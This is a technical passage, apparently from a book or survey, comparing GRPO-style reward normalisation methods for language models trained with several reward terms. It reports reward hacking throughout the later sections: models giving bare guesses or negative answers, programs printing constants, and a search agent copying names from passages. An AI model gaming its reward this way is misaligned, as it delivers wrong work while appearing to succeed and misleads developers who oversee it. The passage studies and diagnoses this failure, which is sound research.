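| Correct, formatted (three) | +1.29 | +1.38 | +1.05 | +1.04 |
| Correct, format error (one) | −0.77 | −1.65 | +0.84 | +0.74 |
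| Wrong, formatted (four) | −0.77 | −0.62 | −1.00 | −0.96 |

With equal weights, GRPO treats the correct answer with a format error like a wrong answer. Normalising the terms separately treats it much worse, so the update pushes hardest against one of the four correct answers. Such a strong correction may be worthwhile if the error made a tool call unreadable, but it is a poor use of the signal if the error was a stray word between two blocks. Giving the format term a weight of 0.1 after normalisation restores the correct answer's positive advantage.

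Olaleye and colleagues describe how GDPO in effect divides a term's weight on each question by the term's standard deviation within the group. A term therefore counts for more on questions where it varies less, unless it doesn't vary at all, in which case it counts for nothing. The effect is small for terms that are always 0 or 1 in groups of four, because the standard deviation can take only two nonzero values. It can be larger with bigger groups or continuous scores.

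### Leaving out the division

A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean and stop:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced this version of GRPO as Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It also drops a division by response length, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers. Each term's contribution stays proportional to its weight. In the example with eight wrong answers, the two formatted rollouts get +0.075 with a format weight of 0.1 and +0.0075 with a weight of 0.01. A single correct answer among eight would get +0.875 from the correctness term.

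Liu, Chen and colleagues made the change for a different reason, which was to remove the division's bias towards very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the size of this bias. For a right-or-wrong reward and a large group, GRPO values a small improvement on a question with success rate p in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

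GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If the reward is 0 or 1, this multiplies the advantage by 2 for a question with a success rate of 50 percent and by 7.1 for one with a success rate of 2 percent, so GRPO gives the harder question about 3.6 times as much weight. Dr. GRPO skips this division and gives both questions the same weight.

Even when the reward has only one term, researchers disagree about whether to keep the division. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that it amplifies noise on questions where rewards hardly vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) left it out when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to express how sure it is, and the scores rose by 0.06 on average. But *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the division speeds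 up learning by adapting the size of the update to each question. In its experiments on mathematics problems, the benefit was strongest in the middle of training.

Leaving out the division has another drawback when the reward has several terms, because a term with a wider range of scores keeps all of its extra influence on the total. In the translation experiment, the Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO also gained readability (0.77) and lost accuracy (0.63), though the trade-off was smaller than with GRPO.

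### The tool-calling comparison

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the three approaches on the *ToolRL* task, where the correctness score ranges from −3 to 3 and the format score is 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question and 512 questions per batch, and repeated each setting five times. The table shows average results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

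| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both measures for both models, with accuracy 2.6 points higher for the 1.5B model and 1.7 points higher for the 3B model. These are averages over five runs, which makes them better evidence than most comparisons of reward designs, but the published table doesn't show how much the runs differed. Accuracy is the unweighted mean of three test categories. Most of the 1.5B model's gain came from the category that tests requests from real users, where accuracy rose from 50.63 percent with GRPO to 55.36 percent with GDPO. On tasks with several turns, which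 are closest to an agent's work, it rose only from 2.04 to 2.50 percent.

Without the division, the 1.5B model learned to choose tools almost as well as with GRPO but never produced the required format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the different ranges of the two terms may also explain it. If two of four rollouts are well formatted and all four are equally correct, GRPO gives the well-formatted two +1. Without the division, they get +0.5. If all four have the same format score, but two have perfect calls and two have the worst possible score, GRPO gives the better two +1 again. Without the division, they get +3. The format signal is then one-sixth as large as the correctness signal. The model may have learned the format under GRPO because the division cancels the terms' weights. If so, a larger format weight might have prevented the failure.

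Other comparisons of GDPO and GRPO give mixed results. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used a seven-term reward to train models to write programs. The reward covered format, syntax, successful execution, test results, similarity to a reference solution and speed. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four programming tests.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
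| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only at the largest size. Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, did best throughout. It adds the weighted terms as GRPO does, but divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between them, counting each term's correlation with itself as 1. Correlations do not depend on scale, so the division does not cancel the weights. In the example with eight wrong answers, only the format term varies, so the divisor is 1 and the formatted rollouts get 0.075 or 0.0075, as in Dr. GRPO. The programming comparison did not include Dr. GRPO, so it cannot show how much the correlations themselves contributed. The comparison also has only one score for each combination.

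### When the terms are correlated

The practical guide cited earlier on cold starts describes a search agent trained with a reward that combined five terms: the F1 of the answer, how well the retrieved text supported it, the cost of the search, redundant searches, and a penalty on actions. A gate made credit for behaviour depend on a correct answer. The author then tried four versions that normalised the terms separately, but none beat the original. They used a method that has the same name as GDPO but was developed independently.

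| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| All five terms normalised separately | Failed |
| Separate terms for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| Strategy terms with a gate | Ran out of memory at about step 213, with no learning |
| Terms based on the added value of each action | No learning by about step 250 |

The author's explanation is that the method needs terms that vary independently, but in a search agent they move together. An agent that searches well tends to support its answers well and to spend more. Normalising these correlated terms separately would then produce conflicting updates that partly cancel. The author adds that the gate had already solved the problem separate normalisation was meant to address.

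This explanation holds when the terms favour different rollouts. Suppose one rollout answers correctly after many searches and gets a penalty of 0.1, while another gives a quick wrong answer and gets no penalty. GRPO compares totals of 0.9 and 0 and gives the correct rollout +1. Separate normalisation with equal weights gives it +1 for correctness and −1 for the penalty. These cancel, so the model learns nothing from the pair. If correctness had a weight of 1 and the penalty a weight of 0.1 after normalisation, the correct rollout would get +0.9.

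Terms that rise together do not cancel but reinforce each other. For two normalised terms with weights w₁ and w₂ and a correlation of ρ, Olaleye and colleagues show that the covariance of the sum with each term is

$$\text{first term: } w_1 + \rho\,w_2, \qquad \text{second term: } w_2 + \rho\,w_1$$

If two reward terms each have unit variance, a correlation of 0.8, and weights of 1 and 0.1, their covariances with the total reward are 1.08 and 0.90. The second term therefore covaries with the reward that drives the update almost as much as the first does, despite having a tenth of the weight.

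The four failures are weak evidence against the method, because running out of memory is an engineering problem, three of the versions also changed the reward terms, and the guide gives no accuracy figures for any version. But the failures do show that separate normalisation is not a safe default for search agents.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, got the opposite result with a search agent that sends several queries at once and then writes a summary of what it found. The reward is the F1 of the answer, plus 0.1 if the agent averages more than two queries per step and another 0.1 if a summary contains the reference answer. Both bonuses require an F1 above zero, so the three terms tend to rise together. The table shows average exact match on seven question-answering datasets, over three runs.

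| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.403 | 0.422 |
| 3B instruct | 0.384 | 0.416 |
| 7B base | 0.403 | 0.445 |
| 7B instruct | 0.400 | 0.422 |

GDPO was ahead by 1.9 to 4.2 points in all four cases. With GRPO, the agent quickly learned the easy task of sending several queries, but its answers and summaries improved more slowly. Correlation alone therefore does not make separate normalisation fail. The direction of the correlation may matter more, because these bonuses accompany correct answers, while the failed agent's reward included a penalty that good searching tends to increase.

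Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the correlation before adding the terms, by converting them into uncorrelated components that each stay as close as possible to one original term. This can turn a reward into a penalty. With weights a and b, where a is larger, the method starts to punish the second term when the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

The threshold is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3, but only 0.20 for weights of 1 and 0.1. In a mathematics experiment with weights of 1 and 0.3, correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. On tool calling with a 1.5B model, the method's training reward was 3.8 percent higher than GDPO's with three terms and 3.9 percent higher with four. Held-out accuracy did not improve, and with four terms it was three percentage points lower.

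All these methods still reduce the terms to one number per rollout. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalisation is therefore just another way of weighting the terms, and that conflicting terms can still interfere with each other. Better scaling also doesn't make a hard term easier to earn. Li and colleagues found that correctness collapsed under both MO-GRPO and Dr. GRPO when an auxiliary term was much easier to satisfy.

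## Why training drifts to the easiest term

If a model can earn one term of a multi-term reward with wrong answers more reliably than it can answer correctly, training may favour those wrong answers. The average reward then rises while accuracy falls. Researchers have defined this failure formally, proved that it occurs in a simplified model of training, and reproduced it in language models. A search agent with a five-term reward appears to have failed in the same way.

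### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a proxy, which is the reward the developer trains on, with the true reward, which is what the developer wants. A policy is a way of behaving. For a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible responses. If J(π) is the average reward of policy π, the two rewards are hackable when some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

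$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the canonical definition and notes that it is strict.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen, as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms.

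The second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half the days, averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. When policies can be random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. Limiting the comparison to policies close to the best does not avoid the problem. Language models sample their responses at random, so adding almost any auxiliary term to a correctness score makes the total hackable relative to correctness.

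Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, because the definition of hackability covers every possible pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues use a narrower definition, which concerns only the best policies under the combined reward. Let J_f be the average combined reward and J* the average true reward. Multi-reward hacking occurs if, for every policy π_f that maximises J_f, there is another policy π with

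$$J_f(\pi_f) > J_f(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi_f) < J^*(\pi)$$

The reward in the fragrance example is hackable, because an agent that was always wrong could average more than one that was right 40 percent of the time. But an agent that earned every term on every question would average 1.5 and have perfect accuracy. If the model can become such an agent, the reward doesn't meet Li and colleagues' definition. Whether a reward meets that definition can therefore depend on what the model is able to do.

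### A model with three behaviours

Li and colleagues study how training reaches a bad policy by reducing the problem to one prompt, two reward terms and three actions. Each term is 0 or 1. The primary term could be correctness and the auxiliary term brevity. One action earns neither term. The auxiliary-favouring action, such as a bare guess, always earns the brevity term. The primary-favouring action, such as a worked solution, usually sacrifices brevity in an attempt to be correct.

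Two parameters set the odds:

- **Compatibility (η)** is the chance that a response earns both terms. It is the same for a guess and a worked solution.
- **Success rate (ρ)** is the chance that a worked solution is correct when it does not earn both terms.

The table shows the outcomes for a success rate of 0.9 and a compatibility of 0.1.

| Outcome | No attempt | Bare guess | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
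| Correct and short | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Correct only | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Short only | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Neither | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| Total correct | 0% | 10% | 91% |
| Average sum of the two terms | 0 | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The worked solution is correct nine times as often, but the guess has the higher average reward. A guess always earns at least one term, while a worked solution sometimes earns nothing. If each term is worth 1 point, the gap is

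$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho) = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

Li and colleagues' theorem covers any rule that treats the two terms alike, gives more for one term than for none, and gives at least as much for both as for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO converges on the guess, even if the model starts out strongly favouring worked solutions. The proof has four main steps:

1. **Compare the rewards.** A guess and a worked solution are equally likely to earn both terms. Otherwise, the guess always earns one term, while the worked solution earns one only with probability ρ.
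2. **Compare the advantages.** If the other rollouts in a group stay the same, raising one rollout's reward never lowers its advantage. The guess therefore has the highest average advantage and no attempt has the lowest.
3. **Eliminate the inactive response.** Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the lowest average is negative and the highest is positive. The probability of making no attempt shrinks to zero.
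4. **Compare what remains.** With only two actions left, a positive average advantage for the guess means a negative one for the worked solution. Training shifts probability to the guess until it reaches 1.

A worked solution can still become more common at first. Li and colleagues started a simulation with a 50 percent probability of no attempt, 5 percent of a guess and 45 percent of a worked solution. The next table shows the direction of the updates at that starting point and at an illustrative later stage. It uses Dr. GRPO, which the proof also covers, because the arithmetic is simpler without dividing by the standard deviation. Each action's update is proportional to its probability times its average advantage.

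| Stage | Action | Probability | Average advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No attempt | 0.50 | −0.510 | −0.255 |
| Start | Bare guess | 0.05 | +0.591 | +0.030 |
| Start | Worked solution | 0.45 | +0.501 | +0.225 |
| Later | Bare guess | 0.05 | +0.086 | +0.004 |
| Later | Worked solution | 0.95 | −0.005 | −0.004 |

At the start, the worked solution gets the larger boost because the model produces it nine times as often. Once the model always makes an attempt, the comparison is between 1.10 and 1.01, and the guess starts to gain.

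Li and colleagues tracked a true reward that gave a weight of 0.9 to correctness and 0.1 to brevity. The reward rose at first, then fell towards 0.19, which is what always guessing would earn. Always writing a worked solution would have earned 0.83. A developer who stopped watching during the early rise would have concluded that the two terms worked well together.

The takeover can be very slow. With groups of eight, the guess reached a probability of 99 percent after 10,235 updates under GRPO and 22,445 under Dr. GRPO. In another case, with a success rate of 0.5 and a compatibility of 0.8, it took about a million updates. These counts depend on the simulation's step size, so they can't be converted into training steps for a language model. The theorem shows where training eventually ends up, but a real run may stop long before then.

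Whether this outcome is hacking depends on the true reward. If the designer cares only about correctness, it is hacking whenever the success rate is above zero. If the designer values the terms at w_P and w_A, with w_P larger, it is hacking only when ρw_P is greater than w_A. If both terms are equally valuable, the guess gives the designer more of what they asked for.

### What the model leaves out

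The theorem describes averaged dynamics, in which each update equals its expected value instead of depending on a random group of rollouts. It also covers only a single step, so the agent never searches or reads a result. Li and colleagues list the two binary terms and the simplified setting among their limitations.

The success rate is also fixed, whereas in real training a model can get better at solving problems, which reduces the gap between the two actions. The gap disappears only if worked solutions never fail, and in that case whichever action was more common at the start takes over.

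The three-action model also lacks an action that reliably earns both terms. This limits how well it represents format rewards, because a correct answer can nearly always follow the required format too. That may be one reason why Jin and colleagues' format reward raised accuracy in eight of twelve comparisons. High compatibility makes the drift mostly harmless in the three-action model, because at a compatibility of 0.95 even the auxiliary-favouring action is correct 95 percent of the time.

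The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which normalises each term separately. In the simulation with a compatibility of 0.1, MO-GRPO also converged on the guess. With a compatibility of 0.2 and the same starting point, it kept the worked solution, while GRPO and Dr. GRPO still switched to the guess. But when guesses made up 20 percent of the initial responses and worked solutions 50 percent, MO-GRPO switched too. Separate normalisation can therefore protect the primary term in this model, but whether it does depends on the starting point and on how compatible the terms are.

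### Brevity and negative answers

Li and colleagues then trained language models with equal weights for correctness and an auxiliary term. They also tried smaller auxiliary weights and a gate. The main experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 500 steps on hard problems from the Big-Math mathematics collection, with responses limited to 512 tokens. They tested the models on 1,498 other problems, and the main measure was pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

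The first auxiliary term gave 1 point to any response shorter than 200 tokens. A developer might reasonably add such a term, and a response can earn the point and still be correct.

| Training | 1.7B pass@4 | 1.7B tokens | 4B pass@4 | 4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
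| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 29 | 0.212 | 9 |
| Equal weights, MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 9 | 0.217 | 9 |

Nine tokens leave room for little more than a boxed number. One problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The 1.7B model trained only on correctness worked through it in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. The model trained on both terms wrote eight tokens and incorrectly answered 1.

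After GRPO training with two equally weighted terms, the 4B model had a higher average combined reward than the model trained only on correctness (1.21 versus 0.70), but its single-attempt accuracy was lower (20.7 percent versus 50.3 percent).

The model trained on both terms still did better than the untrained 4B model, but the untrained model is a weak baseline. Its responses averaged 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut off many of them before they reached an answer. Some of the gain from any training may come from learning to finish within the limit.

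The second auxiliary term gave 1 point to any final answer below zero, to imitate a fault in an answer checker. The correct answer was negative for only about 5 percent of the problems. After GRPO training with equal weights, both models gave negative answers at least 99.9 percent of the time. Pass@4 fell below the untrained scores, to 0.026 for the 1.7B model and 0.041 for the 4B model. Dr. GRPO and MO-GRPO did about as badly.

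### Fast programs that solve nothing

The programming experiments used 3,741 training problems and 185 test problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The auxiliary term rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds in one setting and under 3 milliseconds in the other. Some correct programs met the 60-millisecond limit, but none met the 3-millisecond limit. The table shows pass@4.

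| Training | 1.7B, 60 ms | 1.7B, 3 ms | 4B, 60 ms | 4B, 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.391 | 0.075 |
| Equal weights, MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.016 | 0.372 | 0.123 |

All the models trained with equal weights performed worse than their untrained versions. In published examples from both settings, the 1.7B model wrote programs that printed a constant without reading the input.

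The researchers measured speed in a way that made the auxiliary term easier for wrong programs to satisfy. They ran a large, slow test last, and only if the program had passed all the earlier ones. A program that failed early avoided the slow test, so it was more likely to count as fast. A latency term in a real system could have the same flaw if its tests stop at the first failure.

The 60-millisecond bonus did help the 4B model somewhat. The share of its programs that were both correct and faster than the reference solution rose from 16.4 percent with correctness-only training to 20.1 percent with GRPO and equal weights.

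### Other models and mixed results

The collapse can happen even when the initial success rate is high. Li and colleagues trained Llama models on easier mathematics problems, on which the 3B and 8B models had pass@4 scores of 0.811 and 0.873 before training. Equal-weight GRPO with the negative-answer term reduced these scores to 0.081 and 0.075, while correctness-only training raised them to 0.939 and 0.926.

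Rewarding brevity had less consistent effects. With a 128-token threshold, the 3B Llama model collapsed to bare answers under equal-weight GRPO, but the 8B model kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 by reasoning within the limit. Correctness-only training reached 0.766. The 8B model did collapse under another rule that Li and colleagues tested, even though that rule gives exactly the same GRPO advantages as equal weights when both terms are 0 or 1. This suggests that chance can determine whether training ends in a compromise or the shortcut.

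A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters also gave mixed results. With the brevity term, its median response dropped from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, then recovered but continued to fluctuate. Its final accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.708 when trained on correctness alone. With the negative-answer term, its accuracy matched that of the correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 0.044.

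These experiments show that equal weights can destroy an ability that correctness-only training would improve, but not how often this happens with the terms agent developers normally use. Li and colleagues designed the auxiliary terms to be easy to earn, and their models wrote single responses without calling tools.

### A search agent with five terms

Verma describes a similar failure in the five-term search agent from the previous section. The agent had 4 billion parameters, and Verma trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. An earlier version, rewarded only for correct answers, had levelled off around step 2,000, below the accuracy of a published 3B *Search-R1* agent. It often answered from memory. Verma therefore added four terms to encourage better searching:

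$$R = \text{F1} + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

The last column of the table shows how an agent could do well on each term without finding the answer.

| Term | What the program measures | Intended effect | Easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Overlap with the reference answer | Correct answers | Share a few words with the reference |
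| Grounding | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved text | Answers based on evidence | Copy a name from a passage |
| Cost | Number of tool calls or turns | Fewer unnecessary searches | Search only once |
| Redundancy | Similarity between queries | Fewer repeated searches | Search only once |
| Invalid actions | Malformed tool calls | Readable calls | Write one valid call |

An agent can satisfy all four auxiliary terms with one valid search and a copied name. In the fragrance example, it could search for Curious, find a passage that names Britney Spears and answer "Britney Spears", even though the question asked where she was born.

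Verma gives the weights only as symbols. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, grounding is worth 0.3, and each search subtracts 0.1. The copied answer earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. An agent that searches twice earns 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 if it answers correctly, but −0.2 if it gives a wrong answer that the passages do not support. If it answers correctly less than about 31 percent of the time, copying has the higher average reward, even though a correct answer earns far more than a copied one.

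This is the run mentioned earlier in which the reward held near 0.50 while exact match fell. The book gives the following timeline:

| Step | Training reward | Exact match on held-out questions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving, number of queries under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
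| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses grew and hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Maximum length doubled |

Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off good answers. Doubling it did not prevent another collapse, so Verma concluded that the cause was the reward's structure, which let the agent earn auxiliary points for wrong answers. This makes the length limit an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that the reward caused the collapse. In a later comparison, an agent trained on a plain sum of the terms lost accuracy without collapsing, so the loss of accuracy and the collapse may have had different causes.

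The book's account is also inconsistent. In the text, reward and accuracy diverge at step 1,302, but in the table, accuracy is already falling by step 1,000. The agent searches a lot in the text but makes only about one query per question in the table. The table's query count is more consistent with the reward, whose cost and redundancy terms discourage extra searches.

### Too many searches without the extra terms

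Removing the auxiliary terms did not solve the problem. When Verma trained the agent on F1 alone, it made many unnecessary searches, often with nearly identical queries, and its accuracy did not improve. Training then collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. According to Verma, an extra search occasionally helps and carries no penalty, so training gradually encourages more searching.

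It is unclear which missing term mattered. Verma paused a run without the cost term after about 250 steps and had not yet run one without the redundancy term. A run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618. The book gives no search counts for the F1-only agent, so how much it over-searched is unknown.

Verma also suggests that several terms can prevent a collapse because they do not all stop providing a signal at the same time. But this can also cause the drift, because when all rollouts have the same F1, the agent learns only from the auxiliary terms.

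### How far to trust the case

The search-agent evidence comes from a few runs on one or a few GPUs. Early in the project, Verma compared versions of the agent on only about 36 questions per dataset to choose between them. On a later test with 500 questions per dataset, one version's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 55.6 percent on TriviaQA and from 41.7 to 35.0 percent on Natural Questions.

The book does not give the number of test questions behind the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. If Verma used 36 questions from each of the six datasets in the main results, the total would be 216, and a change of 6.9 points could be due to chance.

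Two larger evaluations of the project's best agent also disagree. Both used 500 questions per dataset, but one gave an average of 30.8 percent and the other 23.1 percent. Verma has not resolved the difference but lists possible causes, including different test files, tool descriptions and answer-extraction code. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the fall Verma attributes to reward hacking. The case illustrates how the terms can interact, but Li and colleagues' controlled comparisons are much stronger evidence that accuracy can fall this way.

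### How the drift shows during training

The total reward rises whether the model is learning the task or the shortcut, so it cannot show the drift, but a separate curve for each term can. In Li and colleagues' experiments on the 1.7B model, the auxiliary term rose first and correctness then fell. When they rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers with equal weight, the model learned to be brief, then to give negative answers. It earned both auxiliary terms almost every time, while accuracy fell below 2 percent.

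An agent's training curves need to cover behaviour as well as reward. Verma's log records each rollout's queries, number of turns, retrieved documents and individual reward terms, and whether the retrieved text supported the answer. It also labels the type of failure, which distinguishes an agent that never found the evidence from one that found it but answered wrongly.

Held-out accuracy provides a check that does not depend on the training reward, but the test has to be large enough. Verma gives the 95 percent margin of error for an accuracy near 50 percent:

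| Test questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

The margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times the margin for a single score. With 500 questions, it is about 6 points, so a fall of 7 points would barely exceed it.

Accuracy can also hide a collapse when the task is very hard. Li and colleagues trained the 3B Llama model on the hard problem set, where it initially solved about 6 percent. Correctness-only training raised this to 20.1 percent. Training with an auxiliary term at equal weight still raised it to 17.2 percent, and the collapse was much clearer from the median response length, which was only eight tokens.

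Repeated attempts at the same problem can provide another clue. After correctness-only training, the 4B Qwen model solved 50.3 percent of problems on a single attempt and 63.4 percent within four. After equal-weight GRPO training on correctness and brevity, it solved 20.7 percent on a single attempt and 22.0 percent within four. The extra attempts barely helped, probably because the model kept giving the same guess.

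Checks also have to continue throughout training. The 30B model that learned to give negative answers had normal accuracy for most of its run, so a test halfway through would have missed the collapse.

Verma found that the number of turns gave an earlier signal. It rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell, as the agent began searching and reading an erratic number of times. Verma recommends saving a copy of the model when the number of turns exceeds about 1.5 times its normal level, then lowering the learning rate or otherwise adjusting the training. The threshold is only a rule of thumb from these runs.

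This signal came from the four failed attempts to normalise the agent's terms separately, not from the plain-sum run. In that run, the agent was making only about one query per question when accuracy had already fallen, so an alarm for too many turns would probably have missed the decline. An unusually low count therefore also deserves attention.

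## How much the weights matter

An obvious defence against this drift is to give the easy term a smaller weight. How much smaller depends on how often the model succeeds at the task, so weights that are safe on one question can be unsafe on another.

### When the worked solution pays more

A short calculation gives the safe weights in the three-action model that Li and colleagues analysed. Let w_P be the weight on correctness and w_A the weight on the auxiliary term, such as brevity. As before, η is the compatibility (the chance of earning both terms) and ρ is the success rate of worked solutions that do not earn both.

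1. A bare guess always earns w_A and earns w_P with probability η, so its average reward is w_A + ηw_P.
2. A worked solution earns w_A with probability η and w_P with probability η + (1 − η)ρ.
3. Subtracting the guess's average from the worked solution's leaves

$$(1-\eta)\,(\rho\,w_P - w_A)$$

The worked solution therefore has the higher average reward when

$$\rho\,w_P > w_A$$

Compatibility changes the size of the gap but not which action scores higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the success rate must exceed 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The table shows an easy and a hard question under these weights, with a compatibility of 0.1.

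| Question | Worked solution correct | Guess correct | Average reward, worked solution | Average reward, guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (ρ = 0.9) | 91% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Hard (ρ = 0.05) | 14.5% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Even on the hard question, a worked solution is correct more often than a guess, but the guess earns more reward on average. Most training sets contain both easy and hard questions. A model's success rate also rises as it learns, so weights that are safe late in training can be unsafe at the start, when the model is still settling on a strategy.

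The rule is exact for Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, because its average update always leads to the action with the highest average reward. In standard GRPO, however, the division can cancel a weight. Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the correctness weight, before GRPO settles on the guess. The table gives results for groups of eight responses, none of which earns both terms.

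| Success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% worked solutions and 5% guesses | GRPO, starting with 10% worked solutions and 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means any auxiliary weight below the correctness weight is safe. A value of 0 means the guess won at every ratio tested, down to a thousandth.

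Poorly chosen weights do less harm under GRPO than under the simple rule on easy questions, and more harm on hard ones. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences in reward. The effect discourages a lone guess in a group of correct solutions but encourages guesses in a group with no correct solution.

The figure of 0.11 is therefore not GRPO's own cutoff for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. GRPO still favored guessing at success rates of 0.2 and below when it started mostly from worked solutions, and at 0.45 and below when it started mostly from guesses. It came closer to the simple rule when a tenth of responses earned both terms and guesses were rare at the start. At a success rate of 0.3, for example, the correctness weight then had to be about 3.9 times the auxiliary weight, compared with 3.3 times under the rule.

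These calculations treat each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for every question. What it learns on easy questions could therefore protect it on hard ones, or the reverse.

### A small weight that failed

Li and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the auxiliary term that rewards negative answers. Every run collapsed to nearly 100 percent negative answers and 2 to 3 percent accuracy, though the collapse came later with smaller weights. Training on correctness alone gave 31 percent accuracy.

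They also trained both Qwen3 models with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in each mathematics setting. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published rates, apply those weights to the final models' scores.

| Model and auxiliary term | Pass@4, correctness only | Pass@4, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weighted reward, correctness-only model | Weighted reward, model trained with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
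| 1.7B, brevity | 0.481 | 0.202 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 0.481 | 0.040 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 4B, brevity | 0.634 | 0.213 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 4B, negative answers | 0.634 | 0.616 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

With equal weights, the 4B model's nine-token answers earned more than real solutions. Reducing the weight to 0.1 made solving the problems the better strategy, but the three runs that collapsed still ended on the shortcut, with a lower weighted reward than the correctness-only model would have earned.

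The GRPO calculation may explain this. Before training, the models solved only 5 to 7 percent of the problems on a single attempt, so many groups of eight would have contained no correct answer, and the smaller weight would have made little difference in those groups. Once a model has stopped writing solutions, it rarely produces the correct ones that the larger weight would reward.

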